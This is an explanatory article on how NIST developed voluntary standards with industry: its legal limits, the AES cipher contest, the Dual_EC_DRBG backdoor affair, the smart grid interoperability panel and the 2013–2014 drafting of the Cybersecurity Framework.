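# How NIST made standards with industry before AI, and what an AI safety consortium took from it

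## What NIST is and how an agency without regulatory power sets standards

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a laboratory within the US Department of Commerce. It keeps the country's standards of measurement, publishes technical guidance, and brings companies together to agree on common practice. It is not a regulator. In November 2023 NIST announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), through which companies, universities and other organisations would help it work out how to test and manage artificial intelligence. NIST had already worked with industry on encryption, the electricity grid and corporate cybersecurity, and those projects provide most of the evidence on what a consortium like AISIC can achieve.

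Congress created NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, largely for commercial reasons. Choi (2024), in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, quotes the then Treasury secretary, who complained that Americans too often bought precision instruments abroad because they had nowhere at home to standardise their own. The bureau began working on computers in 1946, when other agencies asked for help buying and maintaining them, and in 1965 Congress told it to recommend uniform standards for the government's data-processing equipment. In 1988 Congress gave the agency its present name and a broader mandate to help American industry compete. In the findings that open NIST's chapter of the U.S. Code, Congress credits the old bureau with a lead role in "stimulating cooperative work among private industrial organizations".

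### What NIST may and may not do

The U.S. Code lists the functions Congress has given NIST, which range from keeping the national standards of measurement to studying how building materials resist fire. NIST may calibrate instruments, develop test methods, publish data, hold workshops, and work with private organisations on voluntary standards. It may also accept staff, money and equipment from industry and sign cooperative research agreements, the contracts that underlie its consortia. The list does not include the power to order a company to change a product, to inspect its premises or to fine it.

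Congress went further in one field, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure (the systems a country cannot do without, such as electricity supply), and wrote the limits into law. Since December 2014, NIST may not use its work in this field to require anyone to use a particular solution or product, or to build a product in a particular way. Congress also barred every federal, state, tribal and local agency from using information that companies give NIST for this work to regulate them. Reporting duties under other rules still apply.

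NIST has presented its lack of regulatory power as a qualification. In 2013 a presidential order told NIST to lead the development of what became the Cybersecurity Framework, its voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk. *Cybersecurity Framework Development Overview*, a set of NIST slides from that year, has a page headed "Why NIST?" that gives "Non-regulatory federal agency" as the first reason. A company that tells a regulator where its defences are weak is giving the regulator evidence against it. If the company tells NIST instead, the law now bars any agency from using the information that way, at least in cybersecurity. But without regulatory power, NIST cannot make anyone attend its meetings or act on what they produce.

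### Private bodies write the standards, and the government uses them

In the United States, engineering societies, trade associations and specialist standards organisations write most technical standards, and the government mostly uses them. Congress made this the rule in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995, which became law in March 1996. Section 12(d) of the Act, which appears as a note in the U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024), requires all federal agencies to use technical standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" to carry out their policies. Agencies must also consult those bodies, and join in their work where that serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission and budget. An agency that chooses another standard must send its reasons to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises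 federal agencies, and that office reports them to Congress each year.

The detailed instructions are in the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which replaced a version from 1998. The circular's definition of a voluntary consensus standard rests mainly on the process behind it. That process needs five attributes:

- Openness: interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms, and the procedure is transparent.
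- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
- Due process: there are public written procedures, adequate notice of meetings, enough time to review drafts, access to other people's objections, and a fair way of resolving conflicts.
- Appeals: someone impartial hears complaints about procedure.
- Consensus: the participants reach general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, after a fair hearing of comments and objections.

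If the standard includes patented technology, the body also needs clear rules on disclosing and licensing the patents.

An agency has to judge a standard's quality separately, case by case, because none of the five attributes covers it. The circular lists factors to consider, including the level of protection for public health and safety, the costs, and whether the agency could enforce the standard.

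The duty to use consensus standards has a broad exception. An agency may decline a standard that is "impractical", which the Office of Management and Budget defines to include one that would be inadequate or merely less useful than another. Regulators also keep the power to decide how much risk is acceptable, even if they use a private committee's test method to measure it. NIST can help an industry agree on how to measure a risk, but it has no authority to decide how much of that risk a company may take.

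When no suitable consensus standard exists, an agency may take a standard from somewhere else, ask a standards organisation to develop one, write its own, or write one by a process that follows the five principles. The workshops and public drafts that NIST uses for its frameworks look most like the last option, except that NIST decides the final text after participants comment.

### Four kinds of document under one word

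"Standard" is a loose word for what NIST produces. It is useful to distinguish these products by whether anyone can fail to meet them, and how they would find out that they had failed.

Measurement standards are the hardest kind to dispute. For example, NIST prepares, certifies and sells reference materials that laboratories use to check the accuracy of their chemical analyses. If a laboratory's reading differs from the certified value, the difference is the size of its error.

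A technical specification sets out how something must work. NIST issues its own as Federal Information Processing Standards. The best known, FIPS 197, defines the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, a method of scrambling data. NIST runs a validation programme that checks whether other people's versions carry out the method correctly.

Guidelines give advice in varying detail, and NIST publishes most of them as Special Publications. One, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security controls for federal information systems. Many of its controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. As Choi points out, the control on known vulnerabilities calls for fixing them within response times that the organisation sets itself. An auditor can check whether the organisation met its own deadline, but the control includes no figure for judging the deadline itself.

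NIST uses "framework" to mean an organised list of outcomes, with references to other documents, that each organisation adapts to its own circumstances. The leading example, the Cybersecurity Framework, has no minimum requirements, so an organisation cannot fail it.

Over fifty years, NIST's software work has moved down this list from specifications to frameworks. Choi, who teaches law and computer science, sees this as a retreat. In the 1970s and 1980s the agency tried to standardise programming languages and then the whole process of developing software. The first effort was too slow for the market, and the second required experts to agree on good practice, which they did not. Nearly all of the specifications are gone. When Choi wrote in 2024, NIST maintained nine, six of them for cryptography. He thinks the cryptography specifications survived because an encryption algorithm does one job,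 and people can compare candidates by strength and speed.

Choi also considers a more charitable explanation, that a permissive framework first gets everyone to take part and lets NIST tighten the criteria later. He doubts it because he sees no sign of the objective measures of software quality that tightening would require. The history supports his narrow point that a framework cannot separate good practice from bad. It gives less support to the claim that frameworks are useless, and Choi himself grants that they offer a common vocabulary. He also leaves open whether artificial intelligence will follow the path of software or of cryptography. Its core methods are mathematical, which makes cryptography's path more likely, and in 2024 he thought the field still had few enough qualified practitioners for their methods to converge.

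### How voluntary text comes to bind

NIST's documents gain force when someone with power adopts them, most directly through purchasing. The government can refuse to buy products that do not conform to a NIST document, and it can also write the document into a contract, which then binds the supplier. For instance, contractors that store sensitive but unclassified government information have to take into account security standards that NIST set.

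NIST's experience with programming languages suggests that a purchasing rule can establish a standard while the approved product is as good as its rivals, but holds up badly once the market has something better. The American National Standards Institute, a private body, issued a standard in 1968 for COBOL, an early programming language for business, and NIST adopted it in full as a federal specification in 1972. NIST then tested whether vendors' compilers, the tools that translate code into machine instructions, followed the standard. By 1977, more than 61 percent of the government's domestic computer installations used COBOL. NIST later adopted other languages and for a time told agencies to use only approved ones, expecting government purchasing to lead the rest of the industry to adopt them too. Instead, firms such as Microsoft and Apple chose more capable languages that NIST had not approved,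 and agencies turned to off-the-shelf products. By the mid-1980s NIST had dropped the restriction. In Choi's account, non-compliance had become normal.

NIST's standards also spread through regulators. *NIST Plays Increasingly Prominent Role in Privacy Policy* (2015), a law firm's alert to businesses, reports that the Food and Drug Administration had worked the Cybersecurity Framework into its guidance on medical devices within about a year of the framework's publication. The ban on using companies' information to regulate them does not prevent this, because it covers what companies tell NIST, while the framework is a public document that any agency may cite.

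State legislatures can do the same, and many write NIST's weights-and-measures standards into their laws. In 2018, Ohio created an incentive instead of a requirement. A business there gains a defence against lawsuits over data breaches if it has a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. NIST documents are the first three of the six frameworks on the state's list.

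Finally, a court deciding whether a defendant in a negligence case took reasonable care can treat a published standard as some evidence of what careful people do. How much weight that evidence carries is unsettled. The 2015 alert described the legal effect of NIST guidance outside the federal government as "not well developed", and the cases it collects point in different directions. Choi raises the more basic objection that if a framework lets each organisation choose its own precautions, following it proves very little about whether those precautions were reasonable. He finds it hard to believe that lawmakers treat it as proof. His objection seems right for frameworks, but it has much less force against a specification, where conformity has a definite meaning.

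A NIST standard for car odometers went through several of these stages. NIST's weights-and-measures standards are not binding on their own, but California adopted this one as a state rule. Nissan then relied on it to defend against a lawsuit over its odometers. In 2009 a federal court in Tennessee rejected the argument because the standard addressed accuracy and the complaint went beyond that.

One concern is that NIST's guidance can affect companies without the procedural checks that apply to regulation. A regulator that wants to bind companies normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court. NIST follows a similar procedure for its Federal Information Processing Standards, but for most other documents it relies on workshops, meetings and invitations to comment, and courts rarely review the outcome. *NIST Plays Increasingly Prominent Role in Privacy Policy*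 therefore urges companies to get involved early, before voluntary guidance becomes an expectation. Lawyers who advise companies have an interest in saying so, but Ohio's statute, three years later, supported their warning. Companies also have a self-interested reason to attend NIST's meetings, because attendees help write a text that a regulator or court may later use against them.

Since NIST cannot compel anyone, its projects with industry differ mainly in four ways. The first is who took part and whether any one interest dominated. The second is what participants had to contribute, which could be an opinion or could be staff, equipment and a signed contract. The third is whether the project produced a specification that a product can fail or a framework with no pass or fail. The fourth is what led anyone to use the result.

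## Two earlier ways of working with industry: the cipher competition and the smart grid panel

NIST used different methods in two of its best-known projects before AI. For the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), it ran an open contest, chose one winner and published a specification that products can be tested against and either pass or fail. For the smart grid, an electricity network in which utilities and their customers' equipment exchange data, it set up a standing panel of several hundred organisations to agree on which standards the industry needed. The contest produced a cipher that people still trust, but five years later NIST standardised a random-number generator that probably contained a back door, despite warnings from researchers.

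### The cipher competition, 1997–2001

A cipher scrambles data with a secret key. An attacker can try every possible key, so a cipher with short keys becomes less safe as computers get faster. The government's 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES) had keys of only 56 bits. By 1993 NIST had decided that faster computers and better codebreaking were making DES vulnerable.

NIST announced the search for a replacement on 2 January 1997, held a public workshop in April on how to judge the entries, and issued a formal call for designs on 12 September. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) is NIST's own account of what followed. Entrants had to publish their designs and make them available worldwide without royalties. The cipher had to work on blocks of 128 bits, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST would give security the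 most weight, ahead of factors such as licensing costs, speed, memory use and simplicity.

On 20 August 1998 NIST presented 15 candidate ciphers, submitted by companies and universities in twelve countries, and asked cryptographers worldwide to look for flaws in them. A year later it cut the list to five and opened a second round of review, which ran until 15 May 2000. That round drew 37 papers for the final conference and 136 sets of comments, and NIST posted them all on its website.

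Nobody broke any of the five finalists. Each repeats a scrambling step, called a round, many times, so researchers attacked versions with fewer rounds to see how many they had to remove before an attack succeeded.

| Finalist | Submitted by | Rounds in the full cipher | Most rounds attacked by mid-2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | IBM | 16 core rounds, plus 16 simpler mixing rounds | 11 core rounds, with the mixing removed |
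| RC6 | RSA Laboratories | 20 | 15 |
| Rijndael | Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen | 10, 12 or 14, depending on key length | 8, or 9 if the attacker can also use related keys |
| Serpent | Ross Anderson, Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen | 32 | 9 |
| Twofish | Bruce Schneier, Niels Ferguson and four others | 16 | 6, or 7 with another protection removed |

Some of these attacks came from the designers themselves. The Twofish team published attacks on cut-down versions of Twofish, and Daemen and Rijmen described one on six rounds of Rijndael in their original submission. Even the successful attacks were far from practical, because almost all needed more than a billion encryptions of attacker-chosen text under one key.

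NIST used counts of the rounds that survived attack only as a first approximation of each finalist's security. Ranking the finalists by the share of rounds that survived would put Serpent well ahead of Rijndael. But a simple design attracts more attackers in a short review, and so looks weaker than an obscure one. Rounds also differ between ciphers. Twofish needs two rounds to alter a whole word of data, while Rijndael and Serpent need one.

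Speed was easier to measure. NIST ran the designers' code on desktop machines with different processors and compilers, while outside researchers tried the candidates on devices ranging from large computers to smart cards. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts those of other countries, simulated the finalists in hardware. *Hardware Performance Simulations of Round 2 Advanced Encryption Standard Algorithms*, which Weeks, Bean and colleagues wrote under their own names, described the NSA's methods. NIST released the report in May 2000, while the review was still open.

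The final choice was a matter of judgement. A NIST team considered giving each cipher a numerical score but dropped the idea because commenters could not agree on how to weight the criteria. The team also had to decide how many winners to pick. Some commenters wanted two or more, so that users would have a replacement if someone broke one. Vendors objected that customers would expect every product to include all the winners, which would raise costs and expose the makers to more patent claims. In a show of hands at the last conference, most attendees supported a single winner, and NIST agreed.

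NIST announced on 2 October 2000 that it had chosen Rijndael. It said in its slides on the selection that all five finalists seemed secure enough, and that Rijndael offered the best combination of security, performance and flexibility. The US government had picked a cipher by two Belgians over entries from IBM and RSA Laboratories. After another round of public comments on the draft, NIST announced the finished standard, FIPS 197, on 6 December 2001.

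### Why a contest was possible

A contest suited this problem because anyone could check the results. The designs were public, and a good cipher stays secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. Everyone also agreed to measure attacks against the work of trying every key, which takes 2^127 attempts on average with the shortest AES keys. A researcher who claimed a shortcut had to publish it, and others could then check the mathematics.

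This also reduced the problem of self-interest. IBM had good reason to look for flaws in Rijndael, but any flaw it found would still have been real. NIST could therefore rely on the work of competitors, and of the NSA, without having to trust their motives. NIST needed enough expertise to understand the results, but not to produce them all itself.

Testing can show that a cipher is weak but can't prove that it is strong, so NIST based its confidence in Rijndael on the failure of many capable people to break it in about two years. The contest's question was also narrow. All the entrants were designing block ciphers with the same block and key sizes, and most of the remaining disagreement was about how much speed to give up for extra safety.

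### What the standard was worth

NIST later commissioned a study of the standard's economic effects. In *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017*, Leech, Ferris and Scott (2018) surveyed government and private-sector organisations that use encryption, as well as companies that build it into products, and extrapolated from the answers to the wider economy. They estimated a benefit of $250 billion, as CyberScoop reported in *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard*. NIST put the ratio of benefits to costs for the whole economy at 1,976 to 1.

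These figures are much less certain than they look. NIST paid for the study, although the researchers wrote that their views were not necessarily the agency's. At least some respondents answered open invitations, including one sent to the mailing list of IEEE 802, a committee that writes networking standards. People who answer such invitations probably care more about AES than the average company does, and any bias in their answers carries over into the extrapolation.

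The value of AES also depends on what would have happened without it. Triple DES, a strengthened form of the old cipher, was already in many products, and the four losing finalists had survived the same review as Rijndael. If the industry would have settled on one of these anyway, NIST's contribution was to make that happen sooner and with less confusion, which is valuable but worth less than the whole benefit of good encryption. Leech and colleagues were also valuing more than the contest, since what they call the AES programme includes NIST's validation schemes. So the study is reasonable evidence that the standard was worth far more than it cost, but I wouldn't put weight on the exact ratio.

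### Dual_EC_DRBG, a failure in the same field

Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys, and then even a strong cipher gives no protection. In 2006 NIST published SP 800-90, a guideline with four methods of generating such numbers. NIST contributed two of them and the NSA contributed the other two, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC).

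NIST held no contest this time. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (2015), the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey explained that the same people from NIST and the NSA wrote both the guideline and, in parallel, a private-sector standard called X9.82. The X9.82 committee belonged to an accredited standards organisation, so the method had passed through the kind of private body that agencies are supposed to prefer under federal policy.

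Dual_EC relies on two published constants. Whoever chooses them can pick values that let them predict the generator's output, and the NSA had supplied the recommended values. NIST learned of this possibility in 2005, through the X9.82 group. In 2006 researchers found a separate fault, a slight statistical bias in the output that broke the standard's own requirements. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed publicly how a back door could work, and Bruce Schneier wrote about it in *Wired*. Ferguson and Schneier had both been on the Twofish team, whose work NIST had relied on a few years earlier. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret values and no plans to withdraw the method.

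NIST had made one concession by including a procedure for generating fresh constants that nobody could have rigged. But it still recommended the NSA's constants and required products to include them to pass validation. According to Kelsey, nobody seems ever to have used fresh constants. The cr.yp.to blog (2014), a critic of NIST's handling of the affair, counted 73 validation certificates for products with Dual_EC between July 2008 and March 2014. A certificate does not show that customers used Dual_EC, although some versions of a well-known software library from the company RSA used it by default.

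On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and might have put a back door into one that NIST had approved. Within days NIST advised everyone to stop using Dual_EC, the standard in question, and reopened the guideline for comment. The reports also raised doubts about unrelated NIST work, and the privacy group EPIC (2013) asked what part the NSA was playing in the Cybersecurity Framework.

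NIST then asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee recruited seven experts, who each wrote a separate report, and published the results as *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton and one of the seven, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had built in a back door. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, another of the seven, noted that as far as he knew nobody had confirmed the Snowden allegations. Felten believed that NIST had acted in good faith but concluded that it had failed to exercise independent judgement and had deferred extensively to the NSA.

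The main reason was a shortage of expertise. Dual_EC uses elliptic curves, a branch of mathematics in which NIST then had no specialist. Its staff were short of time and concentrated on the methods they understood. When the bias came to light, the NSA said it did not need fixing, and NIST accepted this. Discarding more of the output would have fixed the bias and also closed the back door.

Other pressures had the same effect. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC as first specified, and some companies had built products to the draft of X9.82, so any change would have made existing systems noncompliant. Felten added that standards committees work by compromise and often accept a proposal that has one determined supporter and looks harmless. Kelsey said the small group of editors ignored or played down outside criticism. NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether they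 thought Dual_EC had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise a method that could have one.

Public review found the weakness in Dual_EC before the scandal, and it would probably have found a serious flaw in an AES candidate too. The two cases differed in how NIST treated public criticism. In the AES contest, every candidate had rivals, and NIST had committed in advance to relying on public analysis. With Dual_EC, critics had to persuade an agency that could not judge the mathematics for itself and trusted the method's author. Openness therefore protects a standard only if the people in charge can tell which objections are serious and are willing to act on them.

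The NSA's expertise makes it hard for NIST to solve this problem by avoiding the agency. Federal law also requires NIST to consult the NSA, and the NSA's advice has sometimes been good. In the 1970s the NSA strengthened the internal design of DES in a way that outside researchers understood only years later. But it also argued for the 56-bit key, for which Felten could find no technical justification.

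NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, use open competitions where appropriate, and ensure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. NIST had removed Dual_EC from its draft revision of the guideline by October 2014, and it finished a new written process for cryptographic standards in March 2016. It also promised to name all co-authors, because the original guideline had listed those from the NSA only under acknowledgements. Kelsey doubted that procedures alone would prevent a similar case and put more hope in independent expertise and a change in NIST's culture.

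### The Smart Grid Interoperability Panel

The U.S. electricity grid had more than 3,200 utilities, which bought equipment from hundreds of suppliers, and much of that equipment used proprietary connections that did not work with other makers' products. A contest could not have settled this problem. In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress gave NIST primary responsibility for coordinating a framework of protocols and standards that would let the equipment work together. The act directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power markets, to begin making rules to adopt any necessary standards once it judged that NIST's work had led to "sufficient consensus".

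NIST announced its plan in April 2009, and more than 1,500 people came to three public workshops over the next few months. In November 2009 it set up the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel to continue the work, and in January 2010 it published a first framework that listed 75 existing standards and 16 plans for filling gaps. George Arnold, NIST's coordinator for the project, told Congress in his 2011 testimony, *Empowering Consumers and Promoting Innovation through the Smart Grid*, that the panel had grown to more than 680 organisations, with almost 1,800 people active in its committees and working groups.

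NIST sorted the members into 22 categories of stakeholder, from electric utilities and equipment makers to state regulators and venture capital firms, and gave them an elected governing board. The members disagreed over how to allocate its seats. Utilities argued that they should lead because they keep the power on, while other industries said that utilities lacked expertise in subjects such as communications. In *Opening Remarks* to a FERC conference, Arnold (2011) said that seven kinds of utility and power company each had a seat on what was then a 25-member board, and could also compete for three open seats. (The board had 27 members by the time of his testimony later that year.) Utilities still complained that they had too few seats, and other industries complained that utilities dominated. Arnold took this as a sign that the balance was probably reasonable, but it is weak evidence because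 both sides had a reason to complain whatever the balance was.

The panel identified missing standards and asked private standards bodies to write most of them. By 2011 this work had produced, among other things, a standard for meters that utilities can upgrade after installation, a common format for data on customers' energy use, and a choice of three standards for charging electric cars.

Its other main product was the Catalog of Standards, which describes each standard the panel has accepted as relevant. Entries were meant to cover how mature a standard was, whether anyone could test products against it, and what patents might affect its use. A working group led by a NIST employee also reviewed each candidate for security weaknesses. But the catalog did not force a choice between rival standards. Many utilities already used an older standard called DNP3, and rural cooperatives preferred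 a simpler one called MultiSpeak, so NIST kept both in its framework alongside newer international standards and arranged for technical work to connect them. Keeping both was sensible for an industry with so much equipment already installed, and it made agreement easier because hardly anyone had to give anything up.

### Why the energy regulator declined to adopt the standards

On 6 October 2010 NIST told FERC that five families of standards were ready for regulators to consider. They came from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a private standards body, and covered the exchange of data within and between parts of the grid. Arnold thought they were a good test case. They were mature, companies already used them, and in nine months of consultation nobody had asked NIST to remove any of the 25 standards on its main list.

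The support disappeared once regulation became possible. *Techno-Regulation* (2011), in the trade magazine *Public Utilities Fortnightly*, called the five "dead in the water" by the end of FERC's conference on 31 January 2011. On 19 July, FERC found too little consensus to begin making rules and closed the case (*Order on Smart Grid Interoperability Standards*, 2011).

Power Magazine's *FERC Declines Rulemaking, Tosses Smart Grid Interoperability Standards Back to NIST* quotes the order's two main reasons. Almost everyone who commented opposed adoption, citing gaps in cybersecurity and the risk of unintended consequences from acting too early. FERC agreed, and added that parts of NIST's process did not yet exist when NIST selected the standards. The security concern had some basis, because the panel's own reviewers had recommended updates to the five standards.

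Companies also had a more general reason to object. Arnold had warned FERC at the conference that industry strongly prefers standards to stay voluntary, and that companies would find grounds to oppose the adoption of even those standards they had supported and already used. They worried that rules would leave too little room for old equipment. It was unclear what adoption would mean. FERC had concluded that the 2007 Act did not extend its existing powers, but FERC (2011) recorded in a notice that February that some speakers at the conference feared standards would be enforced in other ways. For example, a state regulator might refuse to let a utility recover its costs from customers unless it followed an adopted standard.

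So the two sides meant different things by consensus. NIST had shown that companies agreed to put the standards on a list and that the body behind them had followed a proper process, but not that companies would accept the standards as rules. Arnold had said that only FERC's process could settle whether regulation was necessary. Membership figures are also weak evidence that companies would accept the standards as rules. NIST told FERC in April 2011 that 555 organisations were taking part, about 95 of them utilities, but an organisation could join without committing to anything the panel recommended.

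Many of those involved did not see the decision as a defeat. FERC called NIST's process the best way to develop the standards and encouraged companies to use it for guidance. The National Electrical Manufacturers Association, some of whose members made products to these standards, welcomed the decision because it wanted adoption to remain voluntary. NIST said that FERC could influence the market by recommending the framework and could still make rules later. This view is fair if companies go on to use the standards. But in January 2011 Congress's auditors had criticised FERC for having no coordinated way to monitor whether they did, according to Power Magazine.

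Hundreds of organisations sent people to the panel's meetings, but in 2011 the government was still paying for the staff who ran it. Congress gave NIST $15.6 million for its smart grid work over the three budget years to September 2011, and the 2009 economic stimulus provided another $17 million. Much of the total went to contractors who handled the panel's administration, and the stimulus money was due to run out in September 2011. NIST planned to turn the panel into an independent organisation, funded mainly by private money, that would continue after the agency's own role ended. Arnold told Congress that finding a business model to support it would take several years.

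## How the Cybersecurity Framework was drafted in one year, 2013–2014

On 12 February 2013, less than two years after FERC declined to adopt the smart grid standards, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to lead the development of a voluntary framework for reducing cybersecurity risk across the country's critical infrastructure. The order gave NIST one year to publish it, and NIST published the framework on the day it was due. NIST collected practices that companies already used and put off most of the subjects on which they had no settled practice. This made the framework quick to write and easy to accept, but it also gave companies' existing habits a great deal of influence over the text, most visibly in a dispute over privacy.

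### The order and the request for information

The order was a substitute for a law. The administration had backed a cybersecurity bill in the previous Congress, but the Senate did not pass it, according to the law firm Hunton's *NIST Releases Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework* (2013). A president can direct federal agencies but generally needs legislation to place new duties on private companies, so the framework had to be something companies would choose to use.

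NIST took its design criteria from the order and lists them in *History and Creation of the CSF 1.1*. The framework had to identify standards that applied across industries, and to be flexible, cost-effective and technology-neutral. It had to help the owners of infrastructure assess their risks, include guidance for measuring how well they carried out the framework, and identify areas that needed more work. In its slides on the order, NIST (2013) also listed a requirement for methods to protect business confidentiality, privacy and civil liberties. Measurement and privacy were especially hard because NIST found little agreed practice to collect.

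On 26 February NIST published a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks questions before it drafts anything. NIST asked organisations how they managed risk, which standards they followed and what difficulties they had, and gave them until 8 April to answer.

NIST held the first of five workshops on 3 April, while answers were still coming in. Its history calls the event an "online-only" broadcast from the Department of Commerce in Washington, although Patrick Gallagher, then NIST's director, addressed people in the room as well as those watching online. In his remarks, which NIST published as *Cybersecurity Framework Workshop*, Gallagher said the right kind of leadership in this case was "to lead by following". He said NIST would not tell companies how to build their products or run their businesses, and that the framework would be useful only if it was the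 companies' own work. He compared the approach to NIST's work on the smart grid.

Gallagher also said that the framework would support a new "baseline", and proposed "cyber hygiene" as one of three main topics for the later workshops. Cyber hygiene means simple precautions that every organisation should take whatever its business, such as keeping antivirus software up to date. Such a baseline would have set a minimum, which the finished framework lacks.

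### How NIST sorted the answers

NIST explained its method in *Initial Analysis of Cybersecurity Framework RFI Responses* (2013). Staff marked the passages in each answer that bore on the RFI's questions, put each passage in a category and noted its key terms. Industries used different words for the same thing, so the staff chose one. "Security requirement", "security measure" and "security control", for example, all became "security control". They then used the key terms to group the passages into themes, and sorted the themes into three categories:

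- Framework principles were characteristics that the framework had to have, such as flexibility.
- Common points were practices that many organisations found useful and had adopted.
- Initial gaps were subjects on which the answers were not good enough to meet the order's goals.

The table gives some of the results, including figures for the gaps from NIST's slides for the second workshop.

| Theme | Category | Share of the 243 answers that discussed it |
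|---|---|---|
| Managing risk instead of complying with fixed rules | Principle | 81.1% |
| Understanding threats | Common point | 75.3% |
| Involving senior management | Common point | 67.0% |
| Industry best practices | Gap | 65.4% |
| Metrics | Gap | 59.2% |
| Privacy and civil liberties | Gap | 52.2% |
| Flexibility | Principle | 35.8% |
| Baseline security | Common point | 20.9% |

These percentages show what people wanted to discuss, but give little indication of whether they agreed. Under flexibility, for instance, NIST quoted an answer warning that too flexible a framework might fail to protect infrastructure adequately. Nearly two-thirds of the answers discussed industry best practices, yet NIST classed the subject as a gap. The count also gave a trade association the same weight as a single company. NIST's programme manager for the framework said the 105 comments received in response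 to a later request really represented thousands of organisations, because associations had answered for their members.

The preference for managing risk over complying with rules was convenient for companies that might otherwise face regulation, but their argument had some force. Several respondents wrote that attackers change their methods faster than anyone can rewrite a list of required controls, and one noted that money spent on compliance could not be spent on reducing risk. Another pointed out that if all companies protect their systems in the same way, an attacker who finds a weakness in one may have found it in all of them, a problem that applies to voluntary frameworks too.

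NIST counted 243 answers in its analysis but gives "over 270" in its history. Part of the difference may be answers that NIST identified as spam or marketing and did not review.

### Pittsburgh and San Diego

The second workshop ran from 29 to 31 May at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. NIST limited registration to 500 people and asked them to read the RFI answers and its analysis of them beforehand. Participants split into parallel sessions on the themes from the analysis. NIST also gave a presentation on conformity assessment, the ways of checking whether someone meets a standard, such as testing, inspection and certification. It later listed conformity assessment as a subject for future work.

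Afterwards NIST published the first of four papers called *Update on the Development of the Cybersecurity Framework* (2013), which set out what it thought people agreed on. The framework would draw on existing practices and suit organisations of different sizes. It would treat cybersecurity as part of a company's general management of risk, and give the company a way to describe how mature its practices were. Four months into the year, NIST still needed better information on privacy, measures of results and dependencies between suppliers. It also needed to know which practices were foundational, so it had not settled what a baseline would contain.

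Chemical Facility Security News (2013), a blog on the security of chemical plants, called the timetable "very aggressive" for any federal agency, and especially for one without regulatory experience. The law firm Venable reported in *NIST Holds Three-Day, Stakeholder-Driven Workshop on Executive Order Cybersecurity Framework Development* (2013) that NIST planned four workshops at this stage. NIST later added a fifth.

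NIST posted an annotated outline on 28 June, according to its agenda for the San Diego workshop. NIST's *DRAFT Outline* (2013), dated 1 July, consists partly of notes on what each section would contain. It proposed five functions (Know, Prevent, Detect, Respond and Recover) and three "implementation levels" to show an organisation's progress. A separate compendium listed existing standards. A law firm's summary on JD Supra (2013) called the core of the framework "largely a blank shell", which NIST expected the next workshop to fill.

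Participants did much of that work at the University of California, San Diego, on 10–12 July. They used the outline's structure to suggest categories, subcategories and matching standards. They also suggested changes to the functions, and NIST's second *Update* (2013) reports that Know became Identify and Prevent became Protect. Many people complained that the order of the functions implied that a company should finish one before starting the next. Others objected that the implementation levels did not fit how many organisations worked, particularly small businesses. The participants agreed that the framework should be "informative, not prescriptive". This agreement and the objections from small businesses made a required minimum much less likely.

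### What the framework contains

NIST published the first full text, *Discussion Draft of the Preliminary Cybersecurity Framework* (2013), on 28 August. It had the three parts that remained in the final version: the Core, the Tiers and the Profiles.

The Core is a long table that runs from general aims down to specific technical documents. The entry below is from the final version, as reproduced in a worksheet from WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities.

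| Level of the Core | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Identify (ID) |
| Category | Asset Management (AM): know which data, people, equipment and systems the organisation relies on, and manage them according to their importance |
| Subcategory | ID.AM-1: "Physical devices and systems within the organization are inventoried" |
| Informative references | Passages in the CCS Critical Security Controls, COBIT 5, ISA 62443, ISO/IEC 27001 and NIST SP 800-53 |

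A senior manager might read only the function and the category. An engineer making the inventory can follow the references to more detailed guidance, such as control CM-8 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. ISA 62443 covers industrial control systems, so it may suit a water company better. The references are examples, and an organisation may use other standards.

The August draft explains that NIST derived the subcategories from the references. The Core could therefore include a goal only if an existing document already covered it. This is the main reason NIST could finish the framework so quickly, and also why the framework offered so little on subjects without established standards.

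The wording of ID.AM-1 changed after the fourth workshop, which NIST held at the University of Texas at Dallas from 11 to 13 September. In August it was an instruction: "Inventory and track physical devices and systems within the organization". Participants in Dallas asked NIST to express the Core as outcomes, and the final wording describes a result that an organisation can reach by any method. It also omits the word "track", so a list made once and never updated would arguably satisfy it.

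The Tiers describe how an organisation manages cybersecurity risk. In the August draft they ran from 0 to 3. An organisation in the lowest tier, Partial, deals with risks case by case, without a formal process. In the next, Risk-Informed, management has approved a process and provided the staff to carry it out. A Repeatable organisation applies its process regularly and updates it as threats change, and an Adaptive one also tries to anticipate new threats. By October NIST had renumbered the Tiers from 1 to 4, according to a later summary on JD Supra.

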